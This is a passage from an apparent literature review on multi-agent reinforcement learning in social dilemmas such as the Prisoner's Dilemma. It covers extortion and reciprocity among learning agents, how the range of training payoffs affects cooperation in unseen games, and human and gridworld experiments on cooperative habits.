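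Social preferences can also produce varied partners for a selfish learner. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) first trains agents that place different weights on other players' rewards. It then trains a selfish agent to respond to them and tests that agent with unfamiliar co-players in games that include versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. The selfish agent's own payoffs are never shared or hidden, so anything it learns about reciprocity has to come from the variety of its partners.

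## Can varied partners teach reciprocity when the game stays the same?

Baker's agents could not be sure how much they and their partner cared about each other's rewards. Varying the partner's strategy can also make agents pay attention to their partner, because they have to work out how it behaves in each game. Recent experiments show that this can lead selfish learners to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. However, the payoffs in these experiments never change, so the results show how agents handle unfamiliar partners but don't show how they would handle unfamiliar games.

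### Partners who share the reward

Some earlier work used games in which both players receive the same reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2021), in *Learning to Cooperate with Unseen Agent via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained recurrent agents in the style of RL² on a game with five levers. Both players score a point when they pull the same lever, and neither can reuse a lever until it has pulled all five. Each partner repeats one of the 120 possible lever orders. The agent trained with 60 partners and was tested with the other 60. Over 50 steps it averaged about 35 points, compared with 10 for random play. Agents that did not receive their previous reward as an input did worse than random.

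Scores with unseen partners rose as the number of training partners grew. But when the researchers picked 60 training partners that resembled one another, scores with unseen partners fell sharply, even though training scores held up.

RL² does less well when partners are hard to predict. *Behaviour-conditioned policies for cooperative reinforcement learning tasks* (Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues, 2021) uses a matrix game in which the partner chooses among five actions with fixed probabilities for ten rounds. The agent bets on the partner's next action, and the bets with the largest rewards also bring the largest losses when they are wrong. RL² solved the task when the partner nearly always chose the same action. As the partner's choices became more evenly spread, RL² fell behind an agent with two separate networks, one trained to predict the partner's probabilities and the other to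 choose an action based on them.

The two-network design also beat an ordinary recurrent agent in a gridworld where two players collect items together. With a skilled partner, it averaged 15.9 steps, compared with 17.8 for the recurrent agent. However, the design needs correct labels for the partners during training.

In games like these, an agent that reads its partner well earns more for both players, but in a social dilemma it can use the same ability to exploit its partner.

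### A mixed pool in the Prisoner's Dilemma

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google trained selfish agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma, which they treat as a stand-in for an endless game. The payoffs were (T, R, P, S) = (2, 1, 0, −1), half those in the running example.

Each learning agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a random fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The program drew each probability uniformly between 0 and 1. The learning agents had recurrent networks that could use the whole history of the game, but they did not receive their partner's type as input.

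The researchers tried two learning algorithms. The first, advantage actor-critic (A2C), is a standard method in which each agent treats the others as part of the environment. The second, which they call predictive policy improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the next moves, observations and rewards. The agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead, then adjusts its probability of taking each action:

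new probability ∝ predicted probability × exp(0.01 × estimated return).

The network first trains on 200,000 games between pairs of random fixed strategies. The agent then adjusts its policy, raising an action's odds by about 5% if its estimated return is 5 points higher than the other's. It plays 20,000 games with the adjusted policy, retrains the network on all the games so far, and repeats the process for 30 phases.

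The learners came to cooperate with each other under both algorithms, and the result held across ten random seeds. Weis and colleagues then changed the training in two ways.

| Training | Outcome between learners |
|---|---|
| Learners and random strategies, identities hidden | Mutual cooperation |
| Learners only | Mutual defection |
| Learners and random strategies, identities revealed | Mutual defection |

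In the version with identities revealed, an agent received either the five probabilities of a fixed strategy or a marker for another learner. It met the same mix of partners but no longer had to infer anything about them, and cooperation disappeared. So varied partners led to cooperation only when the agents had to work out whom they were facing. In the comparison with learners only, PPI's result may have had another cause, because the researchers also replaced its initial training games with random moves. But A2C, which had no such initial training, also ended in defection.

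### How extortion works

Weis and colleagues explain these results through extortion, a strategy in which a player makes cooperation worthwhile for their partner but takes most of the benefit. In this game, cooperating lowers a player's score by 1 point and raises their partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. For a player who values later rounds as much as the current one, cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the next round by more than 50 percentage points.

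Against tit-for-tat, cooperating raises the partner's chance of cooperating next from 0 to 1. Against always-cooperate or always-defect, it makes no difference, so the best reply to both is to defect. Suppose a partner reacts only to the agent's last move, and its probabilities of cooperating after cooperation and after defection are drawn at random. Cooperating raises the partner's chance of cooperating by more than 0.5 in only one case in eight. An agent that trains with partners like these should learn to defect against most of them and cooperate with the few that return cooperation often enough.

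An extortioner can take advantage of such an agent by returning cooperation just often enough. William Press and Freeman Dyson described a family of these strategies in 2012, and *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula for this payoff table. One of these strategies cooperates with probability 5/7 after its partner cooperates and never cooperates after its partner defects. The table shows its average results over a long game.

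| Partner's behaviour | Extortioner cooperates | Partner's points per round | Extortioner's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 36% | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Always cooperates | 71% | 0.43 | 1.29 |

The more the partner cooperates, the more it earns, but the extortioner always earns three times as much. A partner that adapts to raise its own payoff therefore ends up cooperating in every round and earning 0.43 points, when steady mutual cooperation would have earned it 1. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language models can also learn to exploit their partners.

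### From extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation one step at a time.

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. Within a single game, it learned to identify its partner's strategy and move towards the best reply.
2. They froze that agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. The frozen agent could no longer learn between games, but it still adapted during each game, and that was enough to make it exploitable.
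3. They trained two extortioners against each other. Both became more cooperative, within each game and over the course of training.
4. They combined these conditions in the mixed pool. Random strategies gave the learners a reason to keep adapting, which left them open to extortion by one another.

The step from extortion to cooperation is the least intuitive, because two extortioners do badly together at first. If both use the strategy in the table, they eventually defect in the same round, and neither cooperates after that. But each would still respond to cooperation. If one of them cooperated for a single round, it would lose 1 point in that round and gain an average of 2 × 5/7, or about 1.43 points, in the next. Training therefore pushes both towards cooperating more. Selfish learners that start from random policies lack this incentive, because neither responds to the other.

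Behaviour in the mixed pool fits this account. Partway through training, the learners began each game by trying to extort their partner, and cooperation between them then increased. Once they had identified a fixed strategy that did not resemble tit-for-tat, they mostly defected against it.

The evidence for the individual steps is stronger for PPI than for A2C. The A2C extortioner earned about 1.25 points per round against its frozen partner, but its irregular play suggested that it had found a complicated way to confuse that particular opponent. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9, less than it would have earned from mutual cooperation but more than its partner earned. When two A2C extortioners trained together, they first moved towards cooperation, but some of the five runs later fell back into defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. Alternatively, cooperation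 may last only if agents keep meeting random strategies, which these extortioners no longer did.

The researchers also prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, PPI training has an equilibrium at which no small change to an agent's network would improve its predictions of the games it generates. The proof does not establish whether the agents cooperate at that equilibrium.

The usual test of whether these agents reciprocate compares how they play against always-cooperate and always-defect. An agent that plays the best reply to every fixed strategy would defect against both, so this test would show no reciprocity. Comparing always-cooperate with tit-for-tat would be more informative, because both cooperate with a cooperator but only tit-for-tat gives the agent a reason to keep cooperating. An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat and exploits always-cooperate has learned to respond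 to the partner's strategy instead of its past moves.

### Separating fast and slow learners

The idea that mutual extortion can lead to cooperation comes from Meulemans and colleagues, who used the same payoff table but divided the agents into two kinds. Naive learners remember only the current game and update their weights after each batch of 16 parallel games, each ten rounds long. Learning-aware agents keep their memory through 20 games in a row and update their weights only afterwards, so they can see how a naive learner changes from game to game and learn to steer it.

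To learn this, the agent must receive credit for the effect of its actions on the partner's learning. A single action barely affects a naive learner's update, which averages over 16 games, but the update then changes how the learner plays in all 16 of the games that follow. The new training rule counts both facts:

credit for an action = (remaining reward in its own game + later rewards in all 16 games) / 16.

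M-FOS, an earlier method, leaves out the division for the current game, so it gives that game 16 times too much weight. Agents trained with M-FOS on the same task ended up defecting against each other.

When the new agents trained only against naive learners, they learned to extort them. They defected little at first, which encouraged the naive learners to cooperate, then exploited that cooperation towards the end of the 20 games. In mixed training, each learning-aware agent had a 75% chance of meeting a naive learner and otherwise met another learning-aware agent, and it had to infer which it was playing. On average over five seeds, these agents still extorted naive learners but cooperated with each other. They defected when the pool had no naive learners.

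| | Meulemans and colleagues | Weis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who adapts quickly | Separate naive learners, by updating weights between games | Every learner, through its memory during a game |
| Who learns to extort | Separate learning-aware agents that observe 20 games in a row | The same learners, through slower weight updates |
| Other partners in training | Naive learners, 75% of the time | Random fixed strategies, 50% of the time |
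| Outcome without those partners | Mutual defection | Mutual defection |

The main advance in the 2026 study is a single kind of agent that learns both quickly and slowly, so researchers no longer have to assign those roles in advance. The earlier study shows more clearly why the mixture matters. Using exact calculations instead of sampled games, Meulemans and colleagues found that mutual defection is not an equilibrium in a mixed group, because an agent can gain by rewarding a naive learner's cooperation. Mutual tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium either, because small departures from it steer naive learners more quickly. Agents that learn to make these departures still cooperate fully with each other.

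Their analysis also shows that mutual extortion does not always lead to cooperation. In an older method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), an agent calculates how its own policy will affect its partner's next few updates. Two LOLA agents cooperated when they looked only a few updates ahead. When they looked further ahead, both earned little because each was trying to extort the other. They did better when training also included the ordinary selfish update, which treats the partner's current policy as fixed. This update gave each agent a direct incentive to give in to the other's extortion.

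Differences in learning speed can help agents cooperate, even when no agent is designed to steer the others. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), all the agents learn at once from play against the whole population, but at different rates. Selfish agents can then learn to cooperate, which they usually fail to do in pairs, but the cooperation does not last.

Meulemans and colleagues also tested their method in a small two-player version of the gridworld Cleanup. The learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning. When paired with each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with earlier methods and used a freezing beam less often. So the mechanism can work outside matrix games, but the researchers trained new agents for the gridworld and did not test whether the agents trained on the Prisoner's Dilemma could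 play it.

### The same partner in a different game

The agents in the 2026 study had to infer their partner's strategy but never the payoffs. In every training game, the two players' moves fully determined the reward, so the agents had no reason to use rewards to infer which game they were in. A PPI agent in a new game might plan its moves using the old game's rewards.

This matters because the same partner can call for different behaviour in different games. Suppose a partner cooperates with probability p after the agent cooperates and with probability q after it defects. Over a long game, always cooperating earns more than always defecting if

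pR + (1 − p)S > qT + (1 − q)P.

The extortioner in the earlier table has p = 5/7 and q = 0. In the training game, cooperating with it earns 0.43 points per round and defecting earns 0, so cooperating is better. In the low-gain game, (10, 6, 5, 0), cooperating with the same partner earns about 4.29 and defecting earns 5. An agent could therefore identify the partner's strategy perfectly, respond as it did in training, and lose about 0.7 points per round. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating is better in both games, so a test with tit-for-tat alone could make the agent's inference look more general than it is.

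The update rule that Lee and colleagues discovered for the Prisoner's Dilemma is the closest follow-up, because it was trained with a mix of partners and takes the agent's own payoff table as an input. That input could help the rule adjust to a new game, but the payoff table never changed during training, so the rule could not learn how the right response to a partner depends on the payoffs.

The training objective also makes the rule's cooperation with itself weaker evidence than the cooperation between Weis and colleagues' agents. When two copies of the rule played each other, Lee and colleagues gave each the average of their payoffs. In the running example, defecting on a cooperator would earn 1 point instead of 4, while mutual cooperation would still earn 2. The agents in the mixed pool never shared rewards this way.

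*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied both partners and kitchen layouts in a cooking game with shared rewards. It tested two methods that train transformers on records of play, one on other agents' learning histories and the other on expert actions. Both often scored below random play, whether the partners or the layouts were new, and they showed no clear improvement as play continued. The game has no dilemma and players see only part of the kitchen, so the result is only weak evidence about reciprocity. But it shows that a network trained on many partners may fail to adapt to a new one, even when both players want the same thing.

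A more direct test would train agents on social dilemmas, drawing a new partner and a new payoff table for each game. Cooperating with the extortioner above would then be worthwhile in only some games, so an agent could not learn one fixed response to it. The agent would have to combine what it had inferred about the partner with what it knew about the payoffs.

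## What does payoff coverage do to cooperation in unseen games?

The agents in the previous section met many partners but only one payoff table. An agent that trains on many tables might still meet few dilemmas, or only easy ones, depending on how the experimenter draws the payoffs. Payoff coverage is how often, if at all, a training distribution reaches each region of the space of possible games. Experiments with people and simulations of simple learners suggest that coverage strongly affects how much both cooperate in other games. Extra cooperation can come from a habit that suited the earlier games or from understanding the new one.

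### Placing games on a plane

Rescaling a symmetric game so that R = 1 and P = 0 leaves two numbers that describe it:

t = (T − P)/(R − P) and s = (S − P)/(R − P).

This requires R > P. If P is larger, swapping the names of the two actions makes R larger. The running example, (4, 2, 0, −2), and its rescaled version, (12, 8, 4, 0), both have t = 2 and s = −1. The low-gain game, (10, 6, 5, 0), is much further out, at t = 5 and s = −5.

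The lines t = 1 and s = 0 separate the four kinds of game. Within the Prisoner's Dilemma region, three more lines matter for repeated play:

- Grim can sustain cooperation if t ≤ 1/(1 − δ), because the critical discount factor equals 1 − 1/t.
- Steady cooperation earns more than taking turns if t + s < 2.
- Grim does better than always-defect against a co-player who is equally likely to play either if t − s < 1/(1 − δ).

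At δ = 0.7, 1/(1 − δ) is about 3.3. The running example meets all three conditions, while the low-gain game meets only the second.

The square from the first section covers t only up to 2, so no Prisoner's Dilemma inside it has a critical discount factor above 0.5. Grim can therefore sustain cooperation in every Prisoner's Dilemma an agent meets when training on this square at δ = 0.7. The ordering agent from the second section, which plays tit-for-tat in all of them, would look just as good as the payoff-weighing agent. Only games with larger t could show the difference between the two.

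The plane also leaves out the size and level of the payoffs, which can still cause errors in a network that takes the raw payoffs as input, as they did in the memoriser.

### How often random payoffs produce a dilemma

If an experimenter draws T, R, P and S independently from one continuous distribution, all 24 rankings of the four payoffs are equally likely. Half of them have P above R and repeat the other half with the action names swapped, which leaves 12 distinct rankings. Only one of these, T > R > P > S, is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

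| Game | Rankings out of 12 | Share of random symmetric games | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 8% | 25% |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 25% | 25% |
| Chicken | 3 | 25% | 25% |
| Harmony | 5 | 42% | 25% |

"Uniform sampling" can mean sampling evenly from the square or drawing each payoff at random. An agent meets three times as many Prisoner's Dilemmas under the first method.

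Prisoner's Dilemmas are much rarer when the two players have separate payoffs. There are 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings, and four ways to choose which of each player's two actions counts as cooperation. Each choice makes exactly one pair a Prisoner's Dilemma, so 4 of the 576 pairs are Prisoner's Dilemmas, or 1 in 144. If the 600,000 games that Weis and colleagues' agents played had used random payoffs for both players, only about 4,200 would have been Prisoner's Dilemmas.

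*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that most games in a well-known classification of two-player games involve at least some common interest, whereas reinforcement-learning research has concentrated on games of pure conflict. Training on random payoffs would correct that imbalance but still give a learner little practice with the particular conflict in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### How many of those dilemmas cooperation can solve

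A more precise result is possible if the payoffs come from a uniform distribution. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, T is the highest payoff, S is the lowest, and R and P fall at random between them, with R above P. Steady cooperation beats taking turns if R is above the midpoint between S and T, or 2R > T + S. Since R is higher than P, it falls below the midpoint only if both do, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. So three quarters of random symmetric Prisoner's Dilemmas meet the condition.

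The critical discount factor is the distance from T to R divided by the distance from T to P. For a given T and P, R is equally likely to fall anywhere between them. The critical discount factor is therefore uniform between 0 and 1, so the share of dilemmas in which grim can sustain cooperation is δ.

Cooperating first is also risky if the co-player might defect. If the co-player is equally likely to play grim or always-defect, grim is the better reply when R − P > (1 − δ)(T − S). With the distance from S to T scaled to 1, R and P are two random points between them, which are more than x apart with probability (1 − x)². So with x = 1 − δ, the condition holds in a fraction δ² of dilemmas.

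The table shows the expected numbers in 12,000 random symmetric games, of which about 1,000 are Prisoner's Dilemmas. The third column uses the formula 1 − 1/(4δ), which holds when δ is at least 0.5.

| δ | Grim can sustain cooperation | It can, and steady cooperation beats taking turns | Grim is the better reply at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| 0.7 | 700 | 643 | 490 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 722 | 810 |

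At δ = 0.9, only about 100 of the 12,000 games are Prisoner's Dilemmas in which grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation. An agent that reciprocates in every Prisoner's Dilemma would be wrong in fewer than 1% of its training games, so training would do little to teach it to compare δ with the critical discount factor. Drawing δ at random between 0 and 1 for each game would put half the dilemmas on each side of that threshold.

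With separate payoffs, both players' critical discount factors must be below δ, which again happens with probability δ². At δ = 0.7, an agent would meet about one such game in every 294.

### Learning from common or competing interests

Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder (2023), in *Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games*, tested whether the games people have played affect how they approach a new one. Each of 600 online participants played 50 different games once, with three actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 9. For half the participants, the two players' payoffs had a correlation of 0.9, so outcomes that were good for one player were usually good for the other. The correlation was −0.9 for the other half.

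Four of the last 20 games were the same for everyone. One was a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs (9, 8, 3, 2) and a third action that hardly anyone chose. In this game, 53% of people from the common-interest environment cooperated, compared with 34% of those from the competing-interest environment. The two groups' average payoffs were 5.52 and 4.04, respectively. In the other three shared games, 58–64% of the common-interest group chose the action that could lead to the best outcome for both players, compared with 21–32% of the competing-interest group.

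Callaway and colleagues explain the difference through mental shortcuts that work well across an environment as a whole, even if they go wrong in some games. With one shortcut, a player finds the outcome where the worse-off player does best and plays their part in it. With another, a player chooses the action with the highest guaranteed payoff. The first works well when the players' interests coincide and the second when they conflict.

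The first shortcut leads to cooperation in every example game from the earlier sections, including the low-gain game. The second leads to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt examples and cooperation in Chicken and Harmony. Neither compares T with R, so a player using either one can't tell whether there is a reason to exploit a cooperator. Callaway and colleagues point out that someone using the second shortcut may defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma without noticing that defection is better whatever the other player does.

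Neither environment offered much practice with dilemmas. In any symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, the two players' payoffs are negatively correlated across the four outcomes (−0.8 in the running example), so a common-interest environment should contain few such games. In the environment where interests strongly compete, outcomes that give both players 8 are rare, so players can seldom gain much by cooperating.

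The experiment varied where the training games lay, but not how widely they spread. Participants also played only single rounds against changing opponents, so the experiment cannot show whether either group would reciprocate. They always faced others from the same environment, which may have led the common-interest group to expect cooperation. But in the shared Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earned a player 1 more point than cooperating, whether the opponent cooperated or defected.

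Computer simulations show a similar trade-off between shortcuts. Spiliopoulos and Hertwig, in *A Map of Ecologically Rational Heuristics for Uncertain Strategic Worlds*, compared ten shortcuts for choosing an action in one-shot games. In one set of scores from the online supplement, *A map of ecologically rational heuristics*, the shortcut that aimed for the highest joint payoff ranked first when the players' payoffs had a correlation of 0.5 and eighth when the correlation was −0.5. The shortcut that chose the action with the best average payoff for oneself ranked third at 0.5 and second at −0.5.

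### The same dilemma, but longer

A distribution can also change how often cooperation is advantageous while keeping the payoffs similar. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas under rules that either supported cooperation or did not.

| | Cooperative environment | Uncooperative environment |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | (5, 4, 1, 0) | (6, 4, 1, 0) |
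| Critical discount factor | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Chance of another round | 7/8 | 1/8 |
| Games and total rounds in the first experiment | 10 games, 53 rounds | 45 games, 51 rounds |

The two games are close together on the plane, at t = 1.33 and t = 1.67, with s = −0.33 for both. Swapping only their chances of another round would make cooperation unsustainable in the first and sustainable in the second. A measure of coverage based on payoffs alone would therefore leave out most of the difference between the two environments.

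The 96 participants in the first experiment then played a set of one-shot games. In one of them, the Dictator Game, a player divides money with someone who has no say. People from the cooperative environment gave away 22.7% on average, and people from the uncooperative one 9.5%. The researchers had adjusted the starting budgets so that the first group did not begin these games richer. An online version with 237 people found a similar difference, 27.4% against 16.5%. Its recipients had not taken part in the earlier games, so participants could not have been repaying past partners.

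Peysakhovich and Rand suggest that people make a habit of behaviour that usually benefits them. In the first experiment, the effect was clear among people who got at least one of three trick questions wrong, but not among those who got them all right. In a second experiment with 122 people, those from the cooperative environment were also more willing to pay to punish selfish behaviour towards others.

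These results show that cooperative habits carried over to games with no future rounds, where giving cannot earn anything back. By the standards earlier sections apply to artificial agents, this is a failure to respond to changed incentives, even if it is often welcome in people. The experiment compares the two environments only with each other, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from one group becoming more generous and how much from the other becoming less generous.

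### Using one response for several games

Economists have modelled this kind of carry-over by assuming that it takes effort to treat every game separately. In Mengel (2012), *Learning across games*, two players repeatedly face games drawn at random, each with its own frequency. They learn which games to group together and which action to use for each group. Each extra group takes more effort, and players become more likely to use groupings and actions that earn high payoffs.

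Mengel's 2008 working paper proves that if the cost of distinguishing games is small enough and learning converges, players end up close to a Nash equilibrium in every game. They put two games in different groups if no action belongs to an equilibrium of both, and they never use more groups than there are actions.

In a mix of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, Harmony games and Stag Hunts, players learn to separate the first two because the only equilibrium action is to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to cooperate in Harmony. With only two actions, they can form only two groups, so they have to group the Stag Hunt with one of the others. They defect in it if they group it with the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperate if they group it with Harmony. Mutual defection and mutual cooperation are both equilibria of the Stag Hunt, but mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff. Grouping can therefore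 determine which equilibrium players reach in a game that has several.

When telling games apart reduces payoffs by more, players can make mistakes in rare games. Suppose δ = 0.7, the co-player uses grim, and distinguishing the running example from the low-gain game reduces the average payoff by 0.1 points per game. In the low-gain game, always defecting earns about 1.7 points more than cooperating, so treating it separately is worthwhile only if it makes up more than about 6% of games. Below that share, a player does better on average by cooperating in both games, even though defecting would earn more in the low-gain game.

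Players can also make the opposite mistake and defect where cooperating would earn more. In the running example, cooperating with grim earns about 2.7 points more than defecting. But if this game makes up less than about 4% of the mix, a player who habitually defects has no reason to make an exception for it. With random payoffs for both players, Prisoner's Dilemmas that can sustain cooperation at δ = 0.7 make up only about 0.3% of games.

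Mengel uses the same reasoning to explain the Traveler's Dilemma. Two travelers each claim between 180 and 300 dollars for identical lost luggage. The airline pays each of them the lower claim, then transfers a fixed penalty from the higher claimant to the lower one. With any penalty of more than 1 dollar, each traveler does better by slightly undercutting the other, and the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180. Yet in an experiment by Goeree and Holt, about 80% of people claimed 300 when the penalty was 5 dollars.

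If both travellers claim 300 dollars, undercutting by 1 dollar gains only 4 dollars. Players who rarely meet the game with a 5-dollar penalty may therefore group it with a more common one that has no penalty, where claiming 300 costs nothing. When the penalty was 180, about 80% of players claimed 180, as the model also predicts. But the explanation depends on what games the participants played outside the laboratory, which the experiment did not measure.

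Grouping games may have benefits beyond saving effort. *Rule Rationality* (Heller and Winter, 2015) studies players who apply one rule to several games when an opponent may be able to see the rule. In one-shot Chicken, for example, a player visibly committed to defecting in every game gives the opponent a reason to cooperate. A player who judged each game separately would lose that advantage.

### When agents run out of memory

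Bednar and Page (2007), in *Can Game(s) Theory Explain Culture?*, set a fixed limit on memory instead of penalizing its use. They relate their approach to a 2001 model by Samuelson in which agents divide their attention between two games. Bednar and Page's simulated agents are small programs with two internal states. Each agent uses the same program in every game and can vary only its starting state.

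Two states are enough for tit-for-tat. The agent cooperates in state 0 and defects in state 1. It moves to state 0 whenever its partner cooperates and to state 1 whenever its partner defects.

The effect of sharing these states depends on the second game. Bednar and Page took a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs (6, 4, 2, −2) and paired it with each of several other games.

- **A game in which taking turns is best.** The agents learned to use tit-for-tat in both games. Starting in different states made them take turns in the second game, and they kept cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
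- **A game in which defecting is best for everyone.** The agents played grim in the Prisoner's Dilemma and always defected in the other game. The same program did both, because grim turns into always-defect if it starts in its defecting state.
- **A game in which one player should keep cooperating while the other defects.** The cooperating player needs a state that tolerates defection, and tit-for-tat needs two others. With only two states available, the agents defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

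The agents could learn to cooperate when they played only the Prisoner's Dilemma, so the companion game affected both whether they cooperated and how forgiving they were.

Bednar and Page then gave agents ten games at once and changed the mix. With five Prisoner's Dilemmas and one game in which defecting was best for everyone, agents reached mutual cooperation more than 70% of the time in over 70% of runs. When the researchers replaced two of the dilemmas with two more games in which defecting was best for everyone, mutual cooperation exceeded 50% in only 3 of 50 runs, and over 60% of runs had none. This is unusually direct evidence about coverage because only the mix of games changed. However, the researchers measured cooperation on the same games the agents had evolved on, so the result is about interference between familiar games.

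Action names also matter. A game in which defecting is best for everyone is a Harmony game with its action labels swapped. Because the agents' programs refer to actions by name, adding more of these games encouraged the agents to defect, which is the wrong habit for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The extra games might have had a different effect if the labels had matched. An agent that read the payoffs could avoid this problem.

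People can sometimes carry over more than a particular action from one game to another. In *Between-game rule learning in dissimilar symmetric normal-form games*, Haruvy and Stahl (2012) studied people playing a sequence of ten games, three times each. The actions in one game did not match those in the next. According to Spiliopoulos, players reasoned more deeply as they moved between the games.

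### More variety can mean less cooperation

Spiliopoulos trained neural networks on one class of games at a time. The networks cooperated more in new classes if their earlier games had rewarded cooperation. Training on Prisoner's Dilemmas, zero-sum games or games in which one player wanted to match and the other to differ lowered their payoffs in every class tested.

Transfer between games can be superficial, following similarities between payoff numbers, or deep, following similarities in incentives. Networks showed deep transfer only after enough experience with strategically varied games. Yet superficial transfer led to better outcomes in a wide range of games.

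Wider coverage can improve an agent's understanding of a game while lowering cooperation in it. In an unseen Prisoner's Dilemma, two networks that had fully learned to choose the best reply in a single round, as the training encouraged, would both defect. Two networks that mistook the game for one in which cooperating is the best reply could both cooperate and earn more. In repeated games, a better understanding could raise cooperation where δ is high enough and lower it elsewhere.

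The earlier reinforcement-learning studies do not settle how payoff coverage affects reciprocity in unseen payoff tables. Baker's comparison of soft and hard groups comes closest because it varied the training payoffs, but its test always used the original table. The learned regret minimisers lost accuracy outside their training range, but they were not trained to cooperate in repeated dilemmas.

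A direct experiment could train identical agents with the same mix of partners at δ = 0.7 on three payoff distributions. The first would cover a small patch around the running example, the second the square, and the third would use random payoffs. All the agents would then play games on a grid of points across the plane. Agents have no reason to defect against grim in any Prisoner's Dilemma from the first two distributions, but they do in about 30% of those from the third. If breadth helps, only the third group should learn to defect in the low-gain game while still reciprocating in the running example.

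The experimenter would also have to separate the effect of breadth from the effect of practice. With a fixed number of training games, a wider distribution leaves fewer games in each region. An agent trained on random payoffs might fail to reciprocate simply because 11 of every 12 games it played were not Prisoner's Dilemmas. One comparison should therefore fix the total number of training games, and another should fix the number of Prisoner's Dilemmas.

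### Sampling more dilemmas

One remedy is to include more dilemmas than random sampling would produce. This may distort behaviour, depending on whether the agent can see the payoffs.

Suppose an agent cannot see the payoffs and plays a single round of either Harmony, with payoffs (1, 2, 0, 1), or the running example, a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the co-player does, cooperating gains 1 point in Harmony and loses 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent should therefore cooperate if fewer than a third of its games are Prisoner's Dilemmas. Random sampling produces five Harmony games for every Prisoner's Dilemma, so the agent would learn to cooperate in both. If the experimenter raised the share of dilemmas to a half, the agent would learn to defect in both, and cooperation would fall from 100% to zero. The agent would not recognise a dilemma in either case.

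When the payoffs are visible, the best policy can treat each game differently, so oversampling some games need not change what the agent should do. It mainly changes which mistakes matter most during training. A network with limited capacity will use more of that capacity on frequent games and may group the rest together, much as Mengel's players do.

Weighting the games lets an experimenter give the agent more practice on Prisoner's Dilemmas while keeping the training objective an average over the original distribution. If the experimenter raises dilemmas from 1/12 of the games to 1/2, each one should count for 1/6 as much in the training updates, and each other game for 11/6 as much. The agent then estimates the value of its choices in dilemmas from six times as many games. An experimenter who also wants dilemmas to count for more in the objective should leave the weights out.

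The choice of which dilemmas to add also matters. Extra games like the running example would teach reciprocity, but they would also reward agents that reciprocate in every Prisoner's Dilemma. Adding games with discount factors just above and just below the critical value would teach agents when reciprocity can sustain cooperation, but the training signal would be weak because cooperating and defecting against grim earn nearly the same payoff there. Games further from the threshold, such as the low-gain game at δ = 0.7, give a clearer signal. The experimenter should also keep some Harmony games, because an agent that never plays one has no reason to learn that cooperation can be safe without reciprocity.

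## Does cooperation learned in some gridworld dilemmas carry over to others?

An agent in a matrix game only has to choose between two actions, while one in a gridworld also has to interpret the screen, move around and learn which behaviour helps or harms others. The main gridworld studies of social dilemmas test agents with unfamiliar partners, but in games they have already trained on. The clearest tests on unfamiliar maps use games in which all players want the same thing, so they measure coordination rather than cooperation between players whose interests conflict.

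### What changes when a dilemma takes place in space

To do its share in Cleanup, an agent has to find the river, clear the waste and return to the apples, and it earns nothing for the cleaning itself. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* that cooperating in such games takes a sequence of actions, and that the payoff may come much later. The agent must learn a strategy, such as reciprocity, along with the skills to carry it out.

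If the river stays dirty when an agent plays on a new map, the agent may not have recognised the river, may not know how to reach it, or may be leaving the cleaning to others. Its score could be equally low in all three cases.

Agents can play very badly for lack of skill, even when their interests don't conflict. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, trained several kinds of agent on 21 gridworlds. Two were cooking games in which players do best by working together. No agent scored above random play in either game, even with its training partners. The agents never learned to cook, so their low scores aren't evidence of selfishness.

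Eccles and colleagues also gave agents a way to judge which behaviour is cooperative. They had one selfish agent play with one or more "imitators", which learned to measure how nice the selfish agent was to them:

niceness of an action = the imitator's expected return if the selfish agent takes that action − the imitator's expected return before the selfish agent acts.

In Coins, for example, taking a coin of the other player's colour has negative niceness because that player loses 2 points. The imitators earned an extra reward for matching the selfish agent's recent niceness, so the selfish agent did better by being nice. This raised the group's total reward in Coins, Cleanup and Harvest. When the researchers removed the imitators and continued training, the selfish agents went back to free-riding.

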